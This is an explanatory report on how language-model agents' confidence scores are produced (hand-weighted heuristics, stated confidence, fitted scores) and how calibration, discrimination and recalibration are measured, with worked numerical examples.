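# Confidence scores from language-model agents: weighted heuristics and calibration against correctness

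## What an agent's confidence score is

A confidence score is a number attached to a computer system's output that represents how likely the output is to be right. Weather services have long published such numbers as chances of rain. Developers now attach them to the work of language models too, usually on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and often when the model has taken many steps without a person watching.

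A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it plans, calls tools such as a web search or a database, reads the results and repeats until it delivers an answer or a finished task. The programmer Simon Willison says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues call the existing definitions nebulous and include only systems that combine autonomy, complex goals, direct interaction with their surroundings and generality. Some of the products described below, such as a program that reads fields off an invoice, would probably not meet those criteria. The looser definition is more useful for discussing confidence scores because the same doubt about the score arises in both kinds of system.

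An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of steps it takes on one task. A confidence score given at the end has to cover all of those steps, because an agent that opens the wrong document at step two can still write a fluent answer at step nine.

### The number and its uses

Suppose someone asks an agent when a company's first plant opened. The agent searches, reads and returns a record like this (an invented one):

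```json
{
  "answer": "The plant opened in 1987.",
  "sources": ["annual-report-1988.pdf", "company-history.html"],
  "confidence": 0.85
}
```

Real records look much the same. The file-storage company Box offers a service that extracts facts from documents. In an example response in its documentation, a file's title has a confidence score of 0.875 ("MEDIUM") and its type has a score of 0.5 ("LOW"). Box suggests that customers accept values scored 0.90 or higher, verify those between 0.70 and 0.89, and review the rest. Box doesn't store the scores, so a customer who wants to check later how often values scored 0.90 or higher were correct has to save the scores from the start.

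Some developers use the score to decide what to show the reader. Anthropic's *Code Review*, a plugin that checks proposed changes to a program, runs five reviewing agents in parallel and scores each of their findings from 0 to 100. By default it posts only findings that score 80 or above, so the programmer would not see a real bug that scored 79.

More often the number determines whether a person reviews the work. Layerup's *Confidence Engine*, the documentation of an agent for insurance underwriting, gives 90 and 75 as example thresholds. At 90 or above, the recommendation goes out with no mandatory human review. Between the two thresholds, the case goes to an underwriter's queue, where review is optional but encouraged. Below 75, the agent issues no recommendation and a senior underwriter takes over. Agno's *Human routing and eval*, a guide for programmers who build agents, gives a short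 code example that sends an invoice to a human queue if any field is marked "low" and otherwise enters it straight into the database. Low confidence can also lead the agent to do more work. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, studies agents that use confidence to choose between answering at once, retrieving more evidence and deferring.

Confidence scores can also help a program choose between answers. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, describes a coordinating program that collects answers to the same question from several language models, adds up the confidence behind each candidate answer and picks the one with the highest total. This method can go wrong because the models do not share a scale, so one that reports 90% confidence may be less reliable than one that reports 70%. Weighted voting can also combine repeated answers from a single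 model. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small test in which one model answered each prompt 16 times, across eight classification tasks. Votes weighted by the model's stated confidence did better than a plain majority vote, and a numeric scale from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels.

### Where the number comes from

The 0.85 in the plant record could have come about in quite different ways, and the record gives no hint which.

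An agent's confidence score may come from a formula applied to features of the answer. A surface feature is one that a program can measure without knowing whether the answer is true, such as its length or number of references. A composite heuristic score combines several features using weights chosen by hand. *HILL* (2024), a tool for spotting false statements in chatbot answers, adds up five scores with fixed weights. Its designers assumed that a working link to a source is enough to raise confidence considerably. Layerup's score is similar. It is a "weighted composite" of signals about the case file, with deductions for problems such as missing pages or conflicting dates.

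An agent's confidence score may be a number the model itself states. The developer asks for the number along with the answer, and the model generates "0.85" as it would any other text. Researchers often call this stated confidence "verbalized confidence". It requires almost no extra computation and no access to the model's internals.

A confidence score may also be a fitted score, which comes from a formula fitted to past outcomes. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) compute 48 features of an agent's trajectory, mostly statistics of the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words at each step. They multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and convert the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Unlike in other composites, a fitting procedure chooses the weights that best reproduce a record of which past runs succeeded and which failed. A developer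 can also keep the model's stated number and use such a record to correct it, which is called recalibration. In Armstrong's example, a model has claimed 0.90 on average but been right 60% of the time, so recalibration cuts its next 0.90 to about 0.60.

Computed scores and a model's self-assessment overlap a little. Layerup insists that its score is never a model's own rating of its confidence, yet one of the five inputs is the model's uncertainty, inferred from hedged phrasing in its reasoning. *HILL* also asks the model to grade its own answer and includes the grade in its formula.

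People call both composite scores and stated confidence "self-reported" because in both cases the system rates its own work without using any outside record of whether it was right. Some use the term more narrowly. Armstrong, for example, applies it only to a number that the model states. A buyer who reads "self-reported confidence: 0.85" in a product sheet therefore cannot tell whether the model stated that number or the system computed it as a composite score.

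If the 0.85 in the plant record is a composite, it means the answer had most of the features the designer chose to reward, perhaps two sources and a valid format. If it is a stated confidence, it means the model produced those digits when prompted for its confidence. Only a fitted score is tied to outcomes by design. In that case, 0.85 means that about 85% of similar past runs ended in a right answer, and the figure holds only as long as new tasks resemble the old ones.

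### Correctness labels, and why they are scarce

A correctness label records whether an answer or task was right (1) or wrong (0). For the plant question, somebody can look up the year. Exam-style questions come with a reference answer. Code can be tested, and a program can pass the tests without resembling a reference solution. Where none of these checks exists, researchers often use a second language model as a judge. Zhang and colleagues labelled their agent runs this way and checked a subset against human experts, who agreed with the judge 90 to 95% of the time. That agreement is good, but the experts still disputed 5 to 10% of the labels they checked, so some of the labels used to test a confidence score may be wrong.

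Correctness labels for agents are expensive even when the answer is easy to check, because each label requires a full run with all its model and tool calls. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) add in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the label may be available only at the end of a long task. A step in the middle may have no clear label, since its value depends on what the agent does later.

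Correctness labels are much harder to get for open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. Each review took days and required people who had already spent months on the question, so the study covers only two papers. The graders rejected both results, so about two weeks of agent time produced two correctness labels, both zero.

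Shorter professional tasks take less work to grade, but they still take a lot. *GDPval* (2025) tested AI models on real work products from many occupations. Experts compared pairs of unlabelled deliverables, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. These comparisons also yield a preference between two deliverables, and it isn't obvious how to use that preference to decide whether either one is correct.

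Checking whether answers scored 0.85 are right 85% of the time requires answers with that score that have been labelled right or wrong. With fifty of them, chance alone still leaves the measured share of right answers uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. At the pace of *GDPval*, experts would need more than fifty hours to judge those fifty answers, which would check only one point on the scale.

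### Calibration and discrimination

With answers labeled right or wrong, a developer can check two separate properties of a confidence score. Calibration is how closely the scores match the share of answers that are right. If scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, describes calibration as confidence that reliably reflects an agent's performance. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' numerical values.

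A score can be calibrated without being informative. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated over the years, but nobody can use the forecasts to tell wet days from dry ones. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, says that forecast systems that seldom stray from the long-run average offer little more for planning than the average itself. The same is true of an agent that gets 70% of its answers right and gives each one a score of 0.70. The share of all answers that are right is called the base rate, and Lin and colleagues use a constant score equal to it to show that a score can be calibrated without being informative.

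Suppose a colleague forecasts a 95% chance of rain before every wet day and an 80% chance before every dry one. As a probability, 80% is far too high, since it never rains on those days. But anyone who has noticed the pattern can tell from the forecast whether it will rain.

The second forecaster is easier to help. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability" and use "resolution" for a close relative of discrimination. In a note on checking forecasts, Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. The repair requires a record of outcomes, which for an agent means correctness labels.

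How much each property matters depends on the use. A review queue that puts the least confident answers first needs only a good ranking. A fixed cut-off of 0.90, above which no person checks the answers, needs calibration, because without it whoever sets the cut-off does not know what error rate they are accepting. A vote among different models needs scores that mean the same thing for each model. A vote among repeated answers from one model can gain from ranking alone, and *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* presents its improved voting as a use of rank order, not as evidence of calibration.

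### What may be called confidence

The record can contain "confidence": 0.85 whether or not anyone has compared the score with correctness labels. People who build and study agents disagree about whether a score that hasn't been compared this way should be called confidence.

Part of the disagreement is about what "confidence" means. Box describes its score as an estimate of how likely an extracted value is to be correct, and advises customers to track how often high-scoring values turn out right. Layerup wants its score to reflect "genuine evidential quality", and supports this by letting an auditor trace a score of 68 back to each deduction and the document behind it. On this reading, the score summarizes the state of the file but doesn't measure how often such files lead to correct decisions. Agno makes a weaker claim, calling confidence an "agent-provided routing signal". A blog post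 by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, on agents that help caseworkers ties trust to measured accuracy instead. Whichever meaning is intended, the software tends to compare the score with a threshold.

There are three competing views of what an agent's confidence score should be. On the first, a formula over features of the answer is a legitimate score because it is easy to compute, repeatable and open to inspection, and can be used before any correctness labels exist. On the second, a number counts as confidence only after it has been compared with correctness labels, and where there are enough labels, the weights should be fitted to them rather than chosen by a designer's intuition. On the third, the agent itself should be asked, because the model that did the work may have information about its own uncertainty that no count of words or references can capture.

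## The case for scoring confidence from features of the answer

Once a designer has chosen the features and their weights, a program can compute a composite heuristic score for every answer using the same weighted sum. This requires no record of past results and usually no second model.

### How the formula works

The program measures each feature and scales it to a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products. If the total can exceed 1, the program caps it there. Most products then cut the range into bands, with "high" starting at 0.80, for example. For features f₁ to fₙ with weights w₁ to wₙ, the score is

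S = min(1, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ)

Features have to be scaled to the same range before they are added, since one may be a word count and another a yes-or-no check. Length is usually scored as the number of words divided by a target, capped at 1. With a target of 200 words, a 50-word answer gets 0.25, and any answer of 200 words or more gets 1. Some designers instead give full marks to answers within a set range, such as 50 to 1,000 characters, and lower marks to longer ones, to penalize rambling.

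A program can score the number of references with the same capped ratio, so that three earn full marks and a fourth adds nothing. It can also measure their density, for instance as the share of sentences that carry a reference, or test what share of the links open. None of this requires reading the sources. Determining whether a source supports the claim takes an entailment check, in which a second model compares the claim with the cited passage.

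Format compliance is usually scored as 1 or 0. The program tries to parse the answer and checks that the required fields are there. The plant record from the start of this report passes because it is valid JSON with an answer, its sources and a confidence. It would also pass with 1887 in place of 1987. A less strict score is the share of required fields that the agent filled in.

To compute keyword overlap, the program drops common words such as "the" from the question and finds the share of the remaining words that appear in the answer. "When did the company's first plant open?" leaves four words: company, first, plant and open. The answer "The plant opened in 1987" contains one of them, or two if the program treats "opened" as a form of "open", so the overlap is 0.25 or 0.50. Other programs compare the answer with the source text instead. rag-guard, an open-source package that checks answers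 against retrieved documents, computes the cosine similarity of their word counts, which is 0 when the texts share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions.

The program lowers the score each time the answer contains a phrase from its list of hedges, such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure".

A constructed example puts four of these features together:

S = 0.30L + 0.30R + 0.20F + 0.20K

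Here L is min(words/200, 1), R is min(references/3, 1), F is 1 if the format is valid and 0 otherwise, and K is the share of five chosen keywords that appear in the answer. Suppose an agent gives a long wrong answer to one question and a short right answer to another.

| Feature (weight) | Wrong answer | Adds | Right answer | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (0.30) | 240 words, L = 1 | 0.30 | 20 words, L = 0.10 | 0.03 |
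| References (0.30) | three, R = 1 | 0.30 | none, R = 0 | 0.00 |
| Format (0.20) | valid, F = 1 | 0.20 | valid, F = 1 | 0.20 |
| Keywords (0.20) | five of five, K = 1 | 0.20 | two of five, K = 0.40 | 0.08 |
| **Score S** | | **1.00** | | **0.31** |

With a cut-off of 0.80, the system sends the wrong answer and holds the right one for review. Such pairs are easy to construct because no term in the formula depends on whether the answer is true. This example doesn't show how often real agents produce such pairs, and a defender of the formula can fairly reply that long, well-referenced answers may be right most of the time.

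The weights also determine how much of one feature can make up for a lack of another. In this formula, one more reference adds 0.10 to the score, as much as 67 extra words or two and a half keywords. If the agent attached three references to its short answer, the score would rise from 0.31 to 0.61 without any change to the answer itself. A designer who chooses weights of 0.30 and 0.20 sets all of these trade-offs, perhaps without considering them.

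Some designers start with the maximum score and deduct for faults. If the weights add up to 1, this is equivalent to adding points, because subtracting 0.30(1 − L), 0.30(1 − R) and so on from 1 gives exactly S. The two methods give different scores when a check fails to run. The unmeasured feature contributes nothing to an adding formula, so the score drops, whereas a deducting formula keeps the score high because no fault was found.

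### Formulas in published software

A very simple published case is talk_box's *estimate_confidence()*. talk_box is a Python library for building AI assistants, and this function estimates confidence from hedging, assertiveness, length and structure. The documentation gives three example sentences with approximate scores. noos, a library for supervising agents written in the programming language Rust, has a similar function with published constants. It returns 0.7 by default. It returns 0.4 if the reply has fewer than 40 characters or at least two question marks per hundred characters, and 0.2 if both are true. Applying that rule to the same three sentences gives quite different results:

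| Reply | talk_box | noos rule |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 42." | about 0.75 | 0.4 |
| "I'm not sure, but maybe it's 42?" | about 0.35 | 0.2 |
| "I cannot answer that question." | about 0.15 | 0.4 |

The function in talk_box receives only the reply, so "The answer is 42." gets about 0.75 whatever the question was. The first two replies give the same number, so as answers to the same question they would both be right or both be wrong, yet their scores differ by 0.40. That gap makes sense only on the assumption that hedged answers are wrong more often across many questions. The noos rule can't distinguish a plain short answer from a refusal. According to comments in the code, this limitation is known and the rule errs low on purpose. The rule is also a fallback. When a provider releases the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, the library uses those and ignores length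 and question marks.

Inventive AI sells software that drafts replies to business questionnaires. Its *What is a Confidence Score?* describes a system that starts every reply at "High" and lowers the rating for faults. The software measures the percentage of sentences that contain a citation and compares the wording with the source material. It also screens for personal information, risky tone and non-committal phrases such as "it depends". A reply with one cautionary signal drops to "Medium". A reply with few or no citations, or a weak match with its sources, drops to "Low", and the company recommends that a person review it before use.

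Scoring rules can also start at the middle of the scale and add points for evidence. Triage Warden's *Confidence Scoring*, which documents an agent that sorts security alerts, sets a base of 0.5. In its worked example, a suspicious email fails two sender checks (0.15 each), comes from a domain less than a week old (0.20), and contains a web address that matches a phishing pattern (0.25) and that a scanning service has flagged (0.20). Having five indicators adds another 0.20. With the base, these add up to 1.65, although the page gives the total as 1.0, and the cap lowers the score to 0.99.

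That cap discards a lot of information. Without the two findings about the web address, the email would still have three indicators and a total of 1.10, so its score would still be 0.99. A rule in the same documentation automatically quarantines malicious email at 0.90, and both versions exceed that threshold. Triage Warden also describes the agent as calibrated, with about 90% of verdicts correct at a confidence of 0.9, but the supporting table lists expected rather than measured accuracy.

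The most detailed scheme of this kind comes from transparent-confidence, an open-source package for systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and a model writes an answer from them. The package scores each answer from 0 to 100 on three core dimensions:

- Grounding, up to 30 points, depends mainly on whether the sources' support for the answer is "high", "medium" or "low". Conflicts, doubtful citations and complex questions reduce it. Two citations add 1 point and three add 2, up to the maximum of 30.
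- Retrieval, up to 25 points, rewards passages that more than one search method found, high search scores and a variety of documents.
- Consistency, up to 10 points, rewards search scores that lie close together and an explicit statement that the sources don't conflict.

The package divides the sum by 65, the maximum possible, and multiplies by 100 to get a score. It labels scores of 85 and above "Strong", 65 to 84 "Moderate", 40 to 64 "Limited" and anything lower "Insufficient". By default, it recommends answering if the score is at least 65, human review if it is at least 40 but below 65, and not answering if it is below 40, though certain warnings override the score.

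Developers can switch on further dimensions, such as the authority of the sources or the age of the documents, and each one increases the divisor. The score therefore depends on the configuration as well as the answer. For example, an answer that earns all 65 core points scores 100. If the developer switches on the authority dimension and the program can't classify any of the sources, the same answer earns 2 of the 20 new points. By the published tables, its score falls to 67/85, or 79, and its label changes from "Strong" to "Moderate".

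Some composites go beyond surface features. TrustifAI, a Python framework, gives a weight of 0.40 to an entailment check on each sentence, 0.30 to similarity in meaning between the answer and its sources, 0.20 to agreement among repeated answers and 0.10 to the number of distinct sources. Only the last is a simple count. The weights are still set by hand, and the configuration file has a comment with instructions to adjust them to the user's "business priority". Adjusting weights this way makes sense for a score of what a company cares about, but it is an odd way to estimate whether an answer is true.

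### Reasons for using a formula

One practical reason to use a formula is that it can score an agent's first answer. A team that has just built an agent for a new task has no labelled runs for fitting a score, so it must choose between a formula, the model's stated confidence and no score.

A team that starts with a formula and logs its scores can later use labels to check what those scores mean in practice. transparent-confidence includes a tool that takes logged scores and their outcomes, reports how often the answers in each band were right and recommends new thresholds. The readme's example sets a minimum of 30 cases per band. The tool doesn't change the formula, so it won't correct a badly chosen weight.

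Another argument is that scoring from features is fast and cheap. Divesh Sarkar, who wrote rag-guard, objects that using one model to evaluate another is slow, expensive and gives varying results. His package runs in under 5 milliseconds and sends no data off the user's server, which matters to an organisation with confidential documents. rag-eval-node-ts, a package for testing RAG systems, takes under 100 milliseconds per sample in its default mode and needs no account with a model provider. Checks this fast and cheap let a developer score every answer instead of a sample. Sarkar also writes that his approach catches 80% of common RAG failures, but he offers no test to support that figure, so it shouldn't count as evidence.

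Because the formula takes little compute, it could also serve a more limited purpose, as a filter before better checks. RagWarden, another RAG tool, breaks an answer into separate claims and runs its checks in order, starting with those that need the least compute. Simple rules about the retrieved passages are always on. Entailment checks come next, followed by methods such as asking the model again and comparing the answers. The score from the simple rules therefore doesn't have to be final. rag-eval-node-ts also offers a mode other than its default rules for cases that need higher accuracy.

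A formula also gives the same answer the same score every time. If an identical answer scores 68 today and 74 next month, somebody has edited the formula or its settings. This consistency makes the score useful in automated testing, where developers want to know whether a change to the agent has altered its output.

This guarantee covers only the arithmetic. When a model supplies some of the inputs, the score can vary between runs on the same case. Layerup, the maker of the insurance-underwriting agent, acknowledges this. Its score includes signals from a model, so it stores a breakdown that lets an auditor find which signal changed. Before a customer puts a new version of its underwriting rules into use, Layerup also runs the agent on a set of historical cases. By default, the release stops if the mean score moves by more than 3 points or any single case by more than 8. The same tests check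 recommendations against historical outcomes, but the tolerance bands for the score only compare new scores with old ones, so a score that was stable but wrong would pass.

Many buyers like these scores mainly because someone can explain them. The package transparent-confidence attaches a reason to every point. Its developer writes of raw search scores, "You can't explain a 0.73 to a compliance team." Layerup gives an example of what an auditor would see behind a score of 72. The applicant's tax return shows an income of $142,000 and the employer's letter shows $118,500, which takes 22 points off the consistency part of the score. A hard-to-read doctor's signature on page 4 of another document takes 11 points off a different part. An underwriter can open the documents and decide whether the deductions are fair, which she couldn't do if a model had given only the number.

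The explanation is incomplete, though, because someone at the company set the 22 points by judgment. The auditor can trace them to two documents, but not to any evidence that a discrepancy of this size makes a recommendation more likely to be wrong, or by how much.

Formulas over text also work with any model, while some alternatives need word probabilities, which not every interface provides. According to noos, Anthropic's interface did not provide them by default as of April 2026, and noos includes a fallback for such cases. The fallback uses length and question marks instead of a list of hedging words so that it can work in any language. Since these formulas need only text, a developer can switch models and keep the scoring code. The scores may still shift, because a wordier model will score higher on a formula such as S even if it is no more accurate.

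Hand-set rules also let a designer build in caution before anything has gone wrong. Layerup treats an inflated score as more harmful than a suppressed one, because a low score only causes a review. If its agent can't evaluate an essential fact, it escalates the case regardless of the total score. When an answer has to chain together several parts of the documents, transparent-confidence limits grounding to 18 out of 30 points, before any citation bonus. A designer can suspect that such questions are harder, and set a limit like this, without first collecting many labelled failures.

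The last argument is that confidence should be scored independently of the model that wrote the answer. A model that states its own confidence is judging its own work, and it can output "0.95" as easily as "0.55". Pooja Chhabra (2026), in *Building Trust in LLM-Generated Code Reviews*, proposes separating the two roles: "The LLM writes the review. The system evaluates the review." In Chhabra's design, a model marks each item on an engineering checklist as pass, fail or uncertain and quotes code as evidence for failures. A program then computes the confidence score without asking the model how sure it is. It gives each item 1.0 for a pass, 1.0 for a failure with evidence, 0.6 for a failure without evidence or 0.4 for "uncertain", and averages the results.

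AWS gives a related reason in its guidance on reviewing agents' actions. An agent that proposes a high-risk action has already settled on it, so its confidence adds little information. AWS recommends using signals from systems independent of the agent, such as policy checks and anomaly detection.

A formula's independence from the model depends on where its inputs come from. Chhabra's program awards 1.0 for a pass and requires no evidence. A model that carelessly passed every item would get a perfect score, while one that honestly marked half of them "uncertain" and passed the rest would get 0.70. The transparent-confidence package has the same weakness. The developer has to supply the level of support, and the readme lists "LLM-assessed confidence" among the signals that the package uses. In its introductory example, an answer with "high" support and three citations scores 100. By the published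 tables, changing "high" to "low" lowers the score to 65, so if a model chooses the level of support, its opinion can change the score by 35 points.

The answer with "low" support scores 65, just high enough that the default recommendation is to answer without review. With two citations instead of three, it would score 63 and go to a person.

The model can't simply assert a higher score when a program measures all the inputs, though it partly can when the program relies on the model's own report for some of them. Even when the program measures everything, the model writes the text being measured, so it can influence the score by writing more words and attaching more references. Whether that matters depends on whether anything rewards the model for doing so.

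### A measure of completeness

A more modest defense of these scores is that they measure whether an answer is complete and follows the rules, not how likely it is to be right. On this reading, "confidence" is the wrong name for them.

Several of the scores fit this description well. Inventive AI downgrades a reply that contains someone's personal details, even though the reply may be entirely accurate. The company calls its scores "advisory heuristics, not authoritative truth judgments". Scale, an AI company that evaluates other firms' applications, bases its "confidence score" on four areas, which include accuracy, whether the output is professional, and whether the application is liable to produce harmful content. Power RAG's *Confidence Scoring* describes its number as a proxy for how strongly the retrieved passages relate to the question. The scoring function takes those passages as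 input and doesn't use the answer. A low score is a useful sign that the collection probably lacks the right documents, but even when the score is high, a model can misread a relevant page.

According to comments in the noos code, one constant is set at 0.4 so that programs that withhold answers below 0.5 will do so, and another at 0.2 so that stricter programs with a threshold of 0.3 will also react. These values were chosen to trigger responses in other software, not derived from the share of short replies that turn out to be wrong. In GEPA's *RAGAdapter*, part of a tool for improving prompts, the "confidence_score" field defaults to 0.5 when no confidence measurement is available, so a reader of the record cannot tell the default from a real estimate of even odds.

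A completeness score can be useful even if it doesn't predict correctness. If company policy requires two sources for every factual claim, an answer with one source breaks the policy even if the claim is true. A reviewer with a hundred answers to check may well want to see the ones with missing fields first. The designer can check the score without correctness labels, because the answer itself shows whether it has two sources and a valid format. Most of the practical arguments for scoring confidence from features also apply to completeness scores.

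A designer who scores confidence from features of the answer can't assume that one in ten answers scored 0.90 will be wrong. A threshold on a completeness score checks only whether an answer is complete enough.

The transparent-confidence readme warns that the score "is not a probability of correctness unless you calibrate it" against labelled outcomes, and that the package doesn't judge whether answers are correct. One published example scores 100 but still comes with a recommendation for human review. In version 0.2, the developer renamed the input "confidenceLevel" to "supportLevel" because it describes support from sources, not calibrated confidence, but the combined score for grounding, retrieval and consistency is still called "Answer Confidence".

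## The case for testing confidence against correct answers

Some people hold that a number between 0 and 1 counts as confidence only after someone has compared it with correctness labels. They accept that an untested score can be accurate. Their claim is about what a developer can justifiably tell a buyer about the score, and about the answers that score above a cut-off of 0.90.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make this case for language models in general. They argue that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them gives its errors lower confidence. The check needs a confidence score and a correctness label for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide both. Yet they found no calibration results in the public reports they reviewed on nine recent models and model families,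 including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3. They present that review as an illustration, not a survey. They also concede that there is no settled way to define confidence or correctness for open-ended writing.

### Ten answers and two scorers

Write c for the score of an answer and Y for its correctness label, 1 or 0. A score is calibrated if

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every value p that the score takes. In words, a share p of the answers scored p is right. A finite set of answers can only approximate that probability, so researchers summarize the match with several measures, and these can disagree. A constructed example is enough to show how. An agent answers ten questions and gets six right. Two scorers rate the same ten answers:

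| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers with the higher score | 0.90, three right | 0.95, five right |
| Five answers with the lower score | 0.60, three right | 0.85, one right |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure. A program sorts the answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin it takes the gap between the average score and the share of right answers, and then it averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

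ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − average score in bin b|

For scorer A, the answers scored 0.90 are right 60% of the time, a gap of 0.30, and the answers scored 0.60 have no gap. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. Scorer B has gaps of 0.05 and 0.65, which average 0.35.

A reliability diagram plots each of these bins as a point, with the score on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If a score is calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Scorer A has one point on the diagonal and one well below it. Scorer B has a point slightly above the diagonal at 0.95 and another far below it at 0.85. The diagram also shows that B's two points are at very different heights while A's are at the same height, which the ECE leaves out.

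The Brier score does without bins. It is the average squared difference between score and label:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − Y)²

A lower Brier score is better. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected penalty for a confidence score of c is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when c equals p. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster can't improve the expected result by reporting anything but the true probability. Scorer A's Brier score is 0.285 and scorer B's is 0.2925, so B again looks slightly worse.

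The two scorers arrive at almost the same number for opposite reasons. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973, which Lin and colleagues include in their review of agent uncertainty, makes this visible. With the answers grouped by score,

Brier = reliability − resolution + base-rate term

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's score and its accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the base rate, so higher is better. The base-rate term is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and does not depend on the scorer. Scorer A has a reliability term of 0.045 and a resolution of zero, because the accuracy of both its groups equals the base rate. Scorer B has a worse reliability term, 0.2125, but a higher resolution, 0.16.

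AUROC measures only ranking. It is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Scorer A ranks six of them correctly, reverses six and ties twelve, for an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. Scorer B ranks 20 correctly and ties four, for 22/24, or 0.917.

A risk–coverage curve shows how well the ranking works when the agent delivers only its highest-scoring answers and withholds the rest. It plots risk, the share of delivered answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of all answers that are delivered. At 50% coverage, two of the five answers delivered using scorer A are wrong, the same 40% error rate as with no scorer, while all five delivered using scorer B are right. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, which *Same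 Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes as the average error when answers are kept in order of confidence. With ties broken at random, that average is 0.40 for A and about 0.14 for B.

| Measure | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.285 | 0.2925 |
| Reliability term (lower is better) | 0.045 | 0.2125 |
| Resolution term (higher is better) | 0 | 0.16 |
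| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.917 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.14 |

A developer who compared the two on ECE alone would choose A, which doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. B is far more useful, but only to someone who has seen the labels. With a cut-off of 0.80, a common choice, B passes all ten answers, including four wrong ones. Without the labels, a developer couldn't tell from scores of 0.95 and 0.85 that the boundary between right and wrong answers lies between them.

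### Recalibration and what it cannot repair

Recalibration replaces each score with a probability estimated from answers labelled correct or incorrect. It needs only the scores and labels, so it works for a weighted sum, a harmonic mean of several rewards or a confidence score the model generates as text. Three methods are common.

Histogram binning is the most direct method. It sorts past answers into bins by confidence score, then replaces each new answer's score with the fraction of past answers in its bin that were correct. In the example, it changes B's scores of 0.95 and 0.85 to 1.0 and 0.2, and both of A's scores to 0.6.

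Isotonic regression also outputs past accuracies, but it chooses the steps from the data, with the one constraint that a higher score can't map to a lower probability. It starts with each distinct score as its own block. If a block has higher accuracy than the next one up, it merges the two and uses their combined accuracy. It repeats this until accuracy never falls as the score rises. On the ten answers, it gives the same result as binning.

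Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters. It converts the score to log-odds, multiplies by a slope a, adds a constant b and converts back:

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · log(c/(1 − c)) + b)))

For scorer A the best slope is zero, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. For scorer B no finite slope is best, because all five answers in the top group are right and the fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper. This can also happen with real data. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) saw a slope grow to 79,820 in one nearly separable group of questions until they limited the size of each fitting step.

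Recalibration lowers B's Brier score from 0.2925 to 0.08, but A's only from 0.285 to 0.24. In Murphy's decomposition, it removes the reliability term from both scores and leaves the base-rate term minus resolution, which is 0.24 − 0.16 for B and 0.24 − 0 for A. Because A has zero resolution, its best recalibration gives every answer the same confidence.

A strictly increasing map of confidence scores cannot change AUROC, because AUROC depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher score, and the map preserves both order and ties. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives this proof and adds that such a map can change the Brier score. Platt scaling with a positive slope is strictly increasing. Isotonic regression is not always strictly increasing, because it can map different scores to the same value, and the new ties can change AUROC slightly.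 Histogram binning can even reverse the order of two bins if answers in the lower bin were correct more often.

A working system shows the same pattern. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports that isotonic regression roughly halved the ECE of a research assistant's confidence, from 0.325 to 0.164. The ordering of answers by confidence barely changed, with the area under the risk–coverage curve dropping from 0.079 to 0.076. The paper describes the drop as better error discrimination, which overstates a change of 0.003.

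Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call AUROC less interpretable than calibration measures and less useful for deployment. The example suggests that AUROC is more useful when a developer has labels, because a single recalibration map can correct the scores, as with weather forecasts, but not a poor ranking. Improving the ranking requires better features or different weights on the existing ones, perhaps fitted to the labels.

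Recalibration can improve a ranking if it uses a separate map for each kind of question. Khan and Misri tested this on Laya, a model that reads a text and assigns a probability to each option on a list. Laya is a classifier, not an agent, but its probabilities can be used with the same kind of cut-off. The test used 1,065 synthetic items labelled by a language model, with a target of 10% errors. With the original probabilities and a single cut-off, Laya could answer only 6.9% of items. After each group of questions was recalibrated separately, it answered 46.3%, and 10.5% of those answers were wrong. But it answered nearly as many, 45.4%, with the original probabilities and a separate cut-off for each group. Most of the gain therefore came from taking the type of question into account.

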